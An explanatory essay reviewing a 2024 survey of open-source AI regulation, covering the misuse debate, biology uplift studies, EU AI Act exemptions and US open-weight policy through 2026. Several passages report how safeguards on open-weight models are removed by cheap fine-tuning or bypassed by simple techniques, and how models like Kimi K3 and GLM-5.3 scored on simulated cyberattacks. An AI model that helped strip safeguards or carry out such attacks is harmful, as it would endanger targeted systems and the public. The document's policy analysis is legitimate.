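# Elliot McKernon's Review of the Regulation of Open-Source AI Models

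## The 2024 review and its case for and against open release

*Open-Source AI: A Regulatory Review* is a short survey of how the United States, the European Union and China treat AI models released for anyone to download. Elliot McKernon wrote it with Deric Cheng at Convergence Analysis, a non-profit that researches AI governance. They published it in April 2024, just as Meta was releasing Llama 3. A month later it became a chapter of a longer report, which Convergence Analysis meant as a primer on AI regulation for policymakers and researchers. The report covers those three governments because together they have jurisdiction over nearly all the leading AI laboratories.

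The chapter starts with background, goes through the rules in each of the three places, and ends with a part headed "Convergence's Analysis". That part holds four findings:

1. The terms are vague. "Open source" covers many kinds of release, and existing laws do not make clear how to class a partly open model.
2. Open release improves transparency and accountability, but it also spreads dangerous information and makes safety laws harder to enforce.
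3. Developers of open models have no legal duties beyond those of other developers.
4. The EU favours open models, through exemptions from some of its rules.

### What a developer can release

Much of the vagueness arises because a developer can publish several separate things. McKernon and Cheng list four: the model's weights, its training data, its source code, and a licence for free commercial use. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which is the most expensive part of building it. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without paying for that training. The data and code let outsiders check what the model learned from and how. The licence sets out what they may lawfully do with the model.

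Developers decide separately whether to release each part of a model, such as its weights, training data and training code, so McKernon and Cheng call openness a spectrum. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023 but kept back the training data and training code, so the model is open-weight but not open source in the strict sense. McKernon and Cheng could not tell whether EU law would accept it as open source. Most open releases still share about as much as Llama 2 did. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long advocated openness, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). None came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, asks for. Mozilla also gives an example of a fuller release, in which a Swiss public consortium published a national model's weights,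 data and training code together.

The spectrum describes transparency well but is a poor guide to misuse. McKernon and Cheng write that more open models are easier to misuse, but nearly all of that effect comes from releasing the weights. A malicious user who has the weights gains little from the training code, and licence terms will not stop someone who already means to break the law. A developer could publish its code and a description of its data but withhold the weights, giving outsiders considerable transparency with little of the risk.

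The review also undersells what researchers can do with weights alone, repeating the view that outsiders need more than the weights to analyse a model meaningfully. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disagrees. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it counts safety research among the benefits of open weights and mentions its own team's work as an example. AISI adds that users can run the model privately, adapt it to their own tasks, and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw.

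### The argument that the danger grows

The safety case in the review takes only a few lines. Written out as steps, it goes like this:

1. Language models pick up hazardous knowledge from the enormous amount of text they train on.
2. Safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, are a barrier to that knowledge, though a leaky one.
3. Open weights make the barrier much easier to get round.
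4. The more capable a model is, the more harm its misuse could do, and models keep getting more capable.
5. So the potential harm from open models will grow over time.

The claim about open weights is the best supported of these. Outsiders can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. The developer also loses every tool that depends on running the service, such as monitoring for misuse, banning users or withdrawing the model. AISI describes that loss as permanent. McKernon and Cheng conclude that a safety rule that binds a handful of developers is hard to enforce once any motivated person can alter the product.

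The conclusion is shakier because it holds only if nothing else changes, and defences change too. In software, the models that help an attacker find a flaw also help the owner find and fix it first. Defence may be harder in biology, since a new virus can spread round the world in weeks while vaccines take a year or more. The argument also leaves out what people can already get. If a search engine, a closed model or last year's open model gives an attacker the same help, a new release adds little, however capable the model is. None of this refutes the argument, and McKernon and Cheng do write of "potential" harms. But a legislator deciding whether to restrict a release needs to know what difference it would make, and the five steps give no way to estimate that.

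### The study of pandemic agents

McKernon and Cheng quote the conclusion of a single experiment as evidence that misuse could be catastrophic. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people in and around the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including some with no background in biology and some biology graduate students. They asked the participants to play an openly malicious character trying to find out how to obtain a past pandemic influenza virus. The researchers picked a virus to which most people now have some immunity so that the exercise would carry little risk.

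Participants questioned two versions of Meta's largest Llama 2 model side by side, one with its safeguards and one without, and could also search the web. They made the malice obvious so that even the imperfect safeguards of 2023 would usually catch it. The safeguarded version could therefore stand in for a future model with near-perfect safeguards.

The safeguarded version refused almost every overtly malicious request, while the unsafeguarded version nearly always tried to help. No participant gathered everything the task required in one to three hours, though one came very close. Several learned that the task would be feasible for someone with the right laboratory skills. The model also made up references and facts, and participants lost considerable time as a result. When the researchers asked the unsafeguarded model for information that participants had missed, it was able to answer.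 Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models, "no matter how robustly safeguarded", would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents. They proposed making developers liable for large-scale harm that follows from releasing weights.

This design can show how much the safeguards matter but not how much the model matters, because no group attempted the task with the internet alone. Participants had web access throughout, and Gopal and colleagues accept that published sources already contain enough to work out several routes. In *Propaganda or Science*, the blogger 1a3orn found the same problem after checking every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open models. Apart from statements by the AI company Anthropic about data that outsiders cannot see, the evidence was one experiment with no control group. McKernon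 and Cheng list 1a3orn's critique as further reading, but they report the study's conclusion in their own text without mentioning the objection.

Two trials from February 2026 made the missing comparison, and their results differ. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those who could use language models got over 17% right, against about 5% for those with ordinary internet access, an odds ratio of 4.16. The advantage disappeared on one test for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. They suspect this was because participants had to read the literature rather than find it.

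*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the other trial, in which researchers randomly assigned novices to work on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks, either with language models or with the internet only. According to *Bio hazards*, a press account of the trial, it had 153 participants and the models gave no significant advantage. Four people completed the core tasks with AI, and five completed them without it.

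The laboratory trial had only nine completions in all, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it tested models from mid-2025. Still, the two results together suggest that a language model improves a novice's knowledge much more than their practical skill, which is somewhat reassuring but probably temporary. Both trials measure how much AI helps people who already have internet access, but the case for a rule about open release depends on how much an open model helps people who already have access to closed ones, which neither trial measures.

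### Replies from the defenders of openness

McKernon and Cheng present the case for open release through a joint statement on AI safety and openness that Mozilla organised and more than 1,800 people signed. The signatories acknowledge that people can abuse open models, but argue that the same is true of proprietary ones and that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous".

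That last claim comes from ordinary software, where someone who spots a flaw can propose a fix and users install it, but it only partly applies to open-weight models. Researchers who find a dangerous ability in such a model can warn people and help the developer build a better successor, but they cannot repair the copies already on other people's machines. The point about proprietary models is true, but a closed developer can still act after the first abuse comes to light.

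Another argument for open release is that if only a few companies hold the weights of the best models, those companies decide who may use them, for what and at what price, and they also get the wealth. Experiments on misuse don't test this argument, because concentrated power is a separate harm that has to be weighed against misuse. Open release does lower prices for everyone, including attackers. AISI put the cost of one long simulated cyberattack at roughly $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models, compared with about $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models.

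The reply that has most influenced policy is one the review does not use. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), argued that the right measure is marginal risk: the risk a release adds beyond what closed models, existing open models and other sources already make possible. To estimate it, an analyst has to

- specify the threat,
- establish how large the risk already is without open models, and what defences exist,
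- show evidence that open models add to the risk,
- ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition,
- and state the assumptions behind all of this.

They applied the test to earlier research on several kinds of misuse, including bioweapons and cyberattacks, and found too little evidence to say how large the marginal risk was. The US telecommunications agency, the NTIA, adopted the same test in its report on open weights later in 2024.

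Marginal risk supplies the baseline that the five-step argument lacks, but that baseline moves. Each open release becomes part of what is "already available" when the next one is judged. A long series of releases could therefore pass the test one by one, each adding only a little risk, and together add a lot.

Some reject the choice between open and closed release. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane proposed that developers let people use a model through a controlled service without giving them the weights. The developer can then watch for misuse, fix problems as they appear and cut off abusers, while still meeting most users' needs. However, this doesn't serve researchers who need the weights, and all users remain dependent on the provider.

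Anthropic followed this approach in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyber exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into a system) from start to finish on its own. The company gave access only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But structured access works only until another developer releases a comparable model, which Z.ai did about five months later, according to the same source. Z.ai was also somewhat cautious. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August, it held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

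### Safeguards that last

In 2024 nearly everyone in this debate assumed that models contain hazardous knowledge and that safeguards only hide it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues instead filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, so that the model never learned the material. Their models, which at 6.9 billion parameters are small by current standards, resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. Safeguards added after training failed far sooner. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

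This is direct evidence against the phrase "no matter how robustly safeguarded", but it has limits. The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, so a model connected to a search tool regains some of the knowledge that was filtered out. Filtering is also better suited to knowledge confined to a small part of the training data. Hacking skills overlap with programming skills, which are much of what people want from these models, so it is hard to see what a developer would filter out.

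### Open models and cyberattacks in 2026

The strongest open-weight models now come mostly from Chinese companies, and government testers have focused on what these models can do in cyberattacks. In July 2026, the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights.

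In one test, models had to build exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open model until then. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading closed models did so for 20 flaws on average. The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best US models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. However, the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

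The institutes also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this. This affects how to read the scores, because the testers had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public never gets those models in that state. An attacker may well do better with Kimi K3 than with a more capable closed model that refuses to help. The relevant baseline for marginal risk is then GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. Compared with GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 adds six more steps on average and an occasional complete attack.

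GLM-5.3 soon raised the baseline again. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Z.ai, so that comparison needs an outside check. The capability finding has outside support. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an open model.

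Researchers at the institute Epoch AI, which collects its work on the subject under *Open-weight models*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before the updates reached users, at roughly $1,000 each. Open-source projects ordinarily defend users by publishing fixes, but here the published fixes also helped the attacker.

### How far open models trail

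The lag between open and closed models therefore matters, because during it defenders have abilities that attackers cannot yet download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by taking the best open model's score and finding the day a public closed model first reached it. CAISI (2026) matches GLM-5.2 to the closed models it most resembles. The WeirdML benchmark team's *how far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private questions.

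| Source | Date | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, best US open model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| *how far behind are open models* | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
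| *how far behind are open models* | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber ability, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber ability, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The difference between results on public and private benchmarks is the main reason to distrust the smallest numbers. Developers can train towards questions they have seen, deliberately or not, and the WeirdML team suspects that open developers do this more. Some of the difference may arise because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose copies can perform slightly worse.

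AISI had found that open models lagged closed ones in cyber ability by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its July figure meant the gap had narrowed. It warned at the time that the figure did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. On any of these measures, a defender who finds a flaw today with the best closed model has between three and ten months to fix it before an attacker can look for it with an open model of the same strength.

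## What the EU AI Act exempts and what it does not

The EU was the only one of the three governments in the review that was writing special terms for open models into law in 2024. The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is a general law on AI products that came into force that August. Convergence Analysis published its chapter in April, so the chapter uses the numbering of a draft, which doesn't match that of the final Act.

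| Number in the review | Final Act | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(5g) | Article 2(12) | Open-source AI systems |
| Article 28(2b) | Article 25(4) | Suppliers of components for high-risk systems |
| Article 52c(-2) | Article 53(2) | Documentation of GPAI models |
| Article 52ca(5) | Article 54(6) | EU representatives for foreign GPAI developers |
| Section 57 | Recital 89 | Open-source components |
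| Section 60i | Recital 102 | What counts as a free and open-source licence |
| Section 60i+1 | Recital 103 | Components that earn money |
| Section 60f | Recital 104 | Reasons for the GPAI exemption and its limits |
| Section 60o | Recital 112 | Notifying the authorities of powerful models |

The "sections" are recitals, the preamble in which lawmakers explain their reasons. Courts use recitals to interpret the law, but only the articles create duties and exemptions.

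### AI systems and their components

The Act treats models and systems differently. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and a model is the trained part inside it. Article 2(12), as currently worded in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts systems released under free and open-source licences from the whole Act unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. High-risk systems are those for sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices. Article 5 bans certain practices, such as social scoring. Article 50 sets transparency rules. For example, developers must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, and must mark synthetic images and audio.

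McKernon and Cheng mention only the high-risk exception to the open-source exemption. They leave out Article 50, which covers chatbots and image generators, most of what people now build with open models. This omission makes the exemption look far more generous than it is. The systems that remain exempt are mostly ones like spam filters, on which the Act places almost no duties even when a company sells them. In *Open Source and AI*, the French open-source consultancy inno3 similarly finds "a narrow interpretation" of open source in the Act's wording.

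Under Article 25(4), a company that builds a high-risk system normally needs a written agreement with each supplier, setting out the information and technical help the supplier will provide. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, which carries the text as of July 2026, this does not apply to anyone who offers tools or components to the public under an open licence. For example, a volunteer who maintains a free data-cleaning library does not need a contract with a medical software firm that uses it. The European Commission's *Recital 89* encourages, but does not require, such volunteers to publish standard documentation.

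This relief does not cover GPAI models. If a company builds a high-risk system on an open GPAI model, the model's developer is still supposed to agree terms with that company. The Act does not explain how a developer could do this with thousands of companies that downloaded the model without contacting the developer.

### Which duties fall away for GPAI models

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) contain the exemptions that matter most for open-weight language models. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for every provider, meaning whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Article 54 also requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, and Article 55 adds further duties for models with systemic risk.

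| Duty | Closed GPAI model | Open-source GPAI model | GPAI model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
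| Risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission's *Recital 104* gives the reasoning for the exemption and its limits. A developer who publishes a model's weights, along with information on its architecture and use, has already disclosed much of what the documentation would contain. But weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the exemption does not cover those duties.

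Systemic risk ends the exemption because the extra duties are there to reduce harm, and publishing a model's architecture does not stop people from using the model to help with a cyberattack. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and the European Commission can also designate models below that line. A provider may contest the presumption by showing that its model falls well short of the most advanced ones. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not accept safeguards as a reason for taking a model out of the category. That seems right for open models in particular, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

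In their Convergence Analysis review, McKernon and Cheng incorrectly state that the exemptions "do not apply to foundation models (meaning generative AI like ChatGPT)", and a few lines later they correctly list two exemptions that apply only to GPAI models. The first statement would be true of Article 25(4), which excludes all GPAI models, but Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exclude only those with systemic risk.

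### Whether the Act ignores the risks of openness

McKernon and Cheng also write that the Act mentions only benefits of open-sourcing powerful models, and no risks. Recital 112 contradicts this. It covers the rule that a provider must notify the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for GPAI models, within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu ends by explaining that early notice matters for open models because measures to ensure compliance "may be more difficult to implement" after release. McKernon and Cheng cite this recital and note that notification is especially important for open-source models, but they leave out the reason.

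Recital 112 alone would only weakly answer the review's criticism, because it concerns the difficulty of enforcing the law and not what a malicious user might do. Recital 110 is more relevant, because it lists a model's release and distribution strategy and the potential to remove its guardrails as influences on systemic risk. The review is still right that the Act explains the benefits of openness at some length and mentions the dangers only in passing.

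### Whether Llama 2 counts as open source

To qualify for the exemption in Article 53(2), a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The developer can keep its training code and data private. McKernon and Cheng were unsure about Llama 2 because "its source code is not public", but that does not disqualify it.

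The licence is where Llama 2 fails. The European Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, more than a year after the review. They do not bind the courts, but the Commission enforces the Act on the basis of them. They give four examples of licence terms that disqualify a model:

- limits to non-commercial or research use,
- bans on distributing the model or parts of it,
- restrictions that begin above a certain number of users,
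- and separate commercial licences for particular uses.

Under Meta's licence for Llama 2, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. The licence also forbids using the model's output to improve other large language models, although the guidelines accept few limits on use beyond attribution and sharing on the same terms. Meta's ban on dangerous uses is probably acceptable, because the Commission allows proportionate restrictions for safety.

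Money is less of a problem for Llama 2. Meta charges nothing for the weights, and the European Commission allows providers to offer optional paid services alongside a free model. The Commission objects if users can reach a model only through the provider's own paid or advertising-funded site, but anyone can run Llama 2 on their own machines. Meta's requirement that people fill in a form with personal details before downloading could still count against it. The Commission treats compulsory collection of personal data like a charge unless it serves only the model's security, so the answer depends on how Meta used those details.

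The published information on Llama 2 looks adequate. The Commission wants a description of the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what a company needs to build it into a product. Meta published a technical paper and a model card covering most of this.

So Llama 2 is not open source under the Commission's reading, because of a clause that affects only a handful of the world's largest companies. Developers can avoid this problem by using a standard software licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0. Meta is not yet in breach, because providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not expect them to retrain those models where that is impossible or disproportionate.

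### Which Llama models cross the compute threshold

Whether a model is open source ceases to matter for these exemptions once it has systemic risk, so the other thing to check is training compute. For a standard large language model, the European Commission accepts the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and D the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in training. The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

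For Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the sum is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23. The same calculation for two other Llama models gives:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | about 120 times lower |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | about 12 times lower |
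| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 times higher |

The Commission tolerates an error of 30% in these estimates, which would not change any of the results. Llama 3.1 405B, released three months after the review, is presumed to have systemic risk, so it could not qualify for the exemption under any licence. Llama 2 70B is an ordinary GPAI model. Under its present licence, Meta must meet all the basic duties for the model, but under an MIT licence it would need to provide only the copyright policy and the data summary. The smallest Llama 2 may not be a GPAI model, because its estimated compute is below the Commission's rough lower limit of 10^23 FLOP.

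Compute is an imperfect measure of danger, and some strong open models fall below the threshold. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, yet it competed with the leading closed models of its day. Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, can also keep a model below the threshold, because the European Commission does not require developers to count the compute used to train the larger model. They must still count the compute they used to generate training data that is not public.

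### People who alter an open model

The Act's GPAI duties rarely apply to people who modify a model after its release. The European Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

For Llama 2 70B, a third of the training compute is 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The BadLlama project removed Llama 2's safeguards by fine-tuning, and one of its researchers, quoted by Convergence Analysis, put the cost at around $200 even for the biggest model. The Commission's worked examples assume that an A100, a common AI chip, does about 150 trillion useful operations a second. If renting one costs $1.50 an hour, $200 buys about 7 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/4,000 of the compute that would make the person who removed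 the safeguards a provider.

The compute test is only indicative, and the AI Office could argue that removing safeguards changes a model's systemic risk however little compute it takes. But it would have to find whoever removed them, who may be anonymous and outside Europe. The heavier burden probably falls on the original developer. The Commission makes those who modify a model heavily responsible for their changes, partly because the original provider could not reasonably foresee them. That implies the provider should foresee small changes, including fine-tuning that removes safeguards with little compute. A careful developer of an open model with systemic risk would then have to assess the model as though it had no safeguards.

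### Too strict or too lenient

Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution argued in *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022) that the Act's duties on open general-purpose models would expose their developers to legal liability, discourage them from contributing and leave the field to large companies. In *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, joined Hugging Face and others in asking lawmakers to make clear that publishing a component in a public repository does not by itself bring a developer under the Act, and to keep the duties on foundation models proportionate.

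Both papers were about drafts, and lawmakers later met several of these demands. Under Recital 103, offering a component through an open repository does not in itself count as making money from it. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* calls the exemptions good news for the open-source community but warns that they "are not blank cheques". The complaint about over-regulation now applies best to small companies with mixed business models, because a start-up that gives its model to academics and charges businesses loses the whole exemption, just as Meta does.

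Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, argues instead that open generative AI should meet the same standards as proprietary AI, and rejects the claim that open models break up the power of a few large companies. Atkinson would allow only a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research. The Act does nearly the reverse, since its open-source exemption covers a large company that releases a model under the MIT licence for commercial reasons, but not a university that restricts its model to non-commercial research. Article 2(6) gives the university some protection by excluding models developed and used solely for scientific research.

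Atkinson's principle is persuasive, but abolishing the exemption would change little because the exemption is small. Developers would have to write more documentation, which would help companies that build on their models. Foreign developers would also need a representative in the EU, which may be the stronger reason for abolition because the AI Office would have someone to contact. Neither change would make a dangerous model safer, and developers of the most capable models have to meet these duties anyway.

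### Enforcement since August 2026

The GPAI duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations for the first year. It gained powers on 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

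A week earlier, the EU had amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the Omnibus postponed duties for high-risk systems and added new prohibited practices. It kept the open-source exemptions, leaving Article 53(2) unchanged and rewording Article 25(4) without removing its relief for open components. The new prohibitions apply to open-source systems because Article 2(12) has never exempted them from Article 5.

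The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler infers that the Office expects companies to have already worked out whether their models are GPAI models and whether they carry systemic risk. The best-known inquiries since then concern closed developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It also covers an open letter whose signatories want the EU to check the compute and test results that providers declare. Open weights make part of that checking easier, since anyone can count the parameters, but outsiders usually have to rely on the provider for the number of training tokens.

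It is hard to judge how well developers of open models comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act and can expect more questions. The first signatories included the French developer Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, but no Chinese company. Mozilla found that none of sixteen open releases came with a full account of its training data, but this does not prove a breach, because the Act requires only a summary.

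Chinese developers cannot avoid the Act by staying outside Europe. The European Commission counts uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the EU market if people there can download it, wherever the developer is based. The Commission can fine the developer or order it to recall the model, but a recall would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

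## US policy on open weights since Executive Order 14110

The United States had no special rules for open models when the review came out, and federal law still has none. Convergence Analysis found only one federal measure on the subject, Section 4.6 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required the Secretary of Commerce to consult industry, academics and civil society about powerful models with "widely available" weights, and to report to the president. The consultation had to cover the risks of people removing safeguards, the benefits to research, and the voluntary, regulatory and international ways to manage the risks. Section 4.6 placed no duty on anyone who released a model.

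Section 4.2 of the order did place duties on developers, based on compute rather than openness. Companies training a dual-use foundation model, the order's term for a powerful general model that could seriously threaten security or public health, had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. Until Commerce chose a better threshold, these duties began at 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The best-known open models of 2024 also fell below the general threshold. Llama 3.1 405B used less than 40% of that compute, and Llama 2 70B used about 1/120 of it.

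### The consultation and its result

The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. In February 2024 it published questions about definitions, such as whether weights are "widely available" once 10,000 organisations have them or only when anyone can download them. It also asked how the risks and benefits of open models compare with those of closed models, what legal powers the government could use, and how long open models take to catch up with closed ones.

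The National Telecommunications and Information Administration received 332 comments in response to its request for comment on open-weight models. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, and others urged the agency to judge open models by their marginal risk and not to restrict them without evidence. OpenAI, which then kept the weights of its main models closed, put more emphasis on testing a model for severe risks before deciding how to release it.

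NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) concluded that the evidence could not show that restrictions on open weights were warranted, or that they never would be. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* weighed three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting them. NTIA chose monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time", but wanted the government to keep the option of restricting certain classes of model.

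NTIA's reasoning rests on marginal risk. It wanted to avoid treating open models more strictly than other technology that poses a similar danger. It accepted that developers lose control of open weights. Mistral, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it. But people also get round the safeguards of closed models, through prompts or by fine-tuning through the developer's own service. NTIA could not say how much risk open weights add. In a passage quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), it wrote that measuring the marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even with a perfect forecast of what models will be able to do.

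NTIA therefore proposed a cycle:

1. Collect evidence, by funding research, encouraging standards and, if appropriate, compelling developers of both open and closed models to submit to audits and disclose information.
2. Evaluate it, by tracking how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones, developing benchmarks, and keeping enough experts in government to interpret the results.
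3. Act on it, by restricting access to models or reducing the risk some other way.

Closed models serve as an early warning in this scheme because a dangerous ability usually appears in one of them first, which gives the government time to decide what to do before an open model has the same ability. NTIA admitted that it might still not have enough evidence to justify a restriction until after developers had released models with the dangerous ability.

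Governments now have less time to respond. NTIA's report came nine months after Biden's order, but AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. A government that began a similar consultation when a closed model first showed a new hacking skill would probably finish after an open model had it too. The cycle can work only if officials settle their thresholds and legal powers in advance, and NTIA left the thresholds for later.

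### What changed in 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The revocation ended the reporting duty, and NTIA's advice had never been binding.

A week earlier, the outgoing administration had issued the first US export controls on model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 FLOP or more to many countries. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since restricting them would achieve little when a better model was free to download. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, days before companies had to comply.

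In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration went further than NTIA and actively supported open models. It let developers decide whether to publish weights, promised start-ups and academics better access to computing power, and treated the spread of American open models abroad as a strategic advantage. It also told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

### Testing before release

By 2026 closed models had become much better at hacking, and the administration wanted to see them before the public did. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

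Participation is voluntary, but ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter to get a licence before giving any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to its closed models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. It waited two weeks for limited permission to release Mythos 5 (Kitson, 2026, *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*). Commerce could restrict access because every user reached the models through a service Anthropic controlled. The same letter would have achieved very little if the weights had already been public.

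Officials were also discussing restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Much of the US technology industry objected. On 24 July more than 200 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft published. They conceded that modified versions of a released model are "difficult to trace or reverse", but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. They asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and opposed "premature restrictions" on open models.

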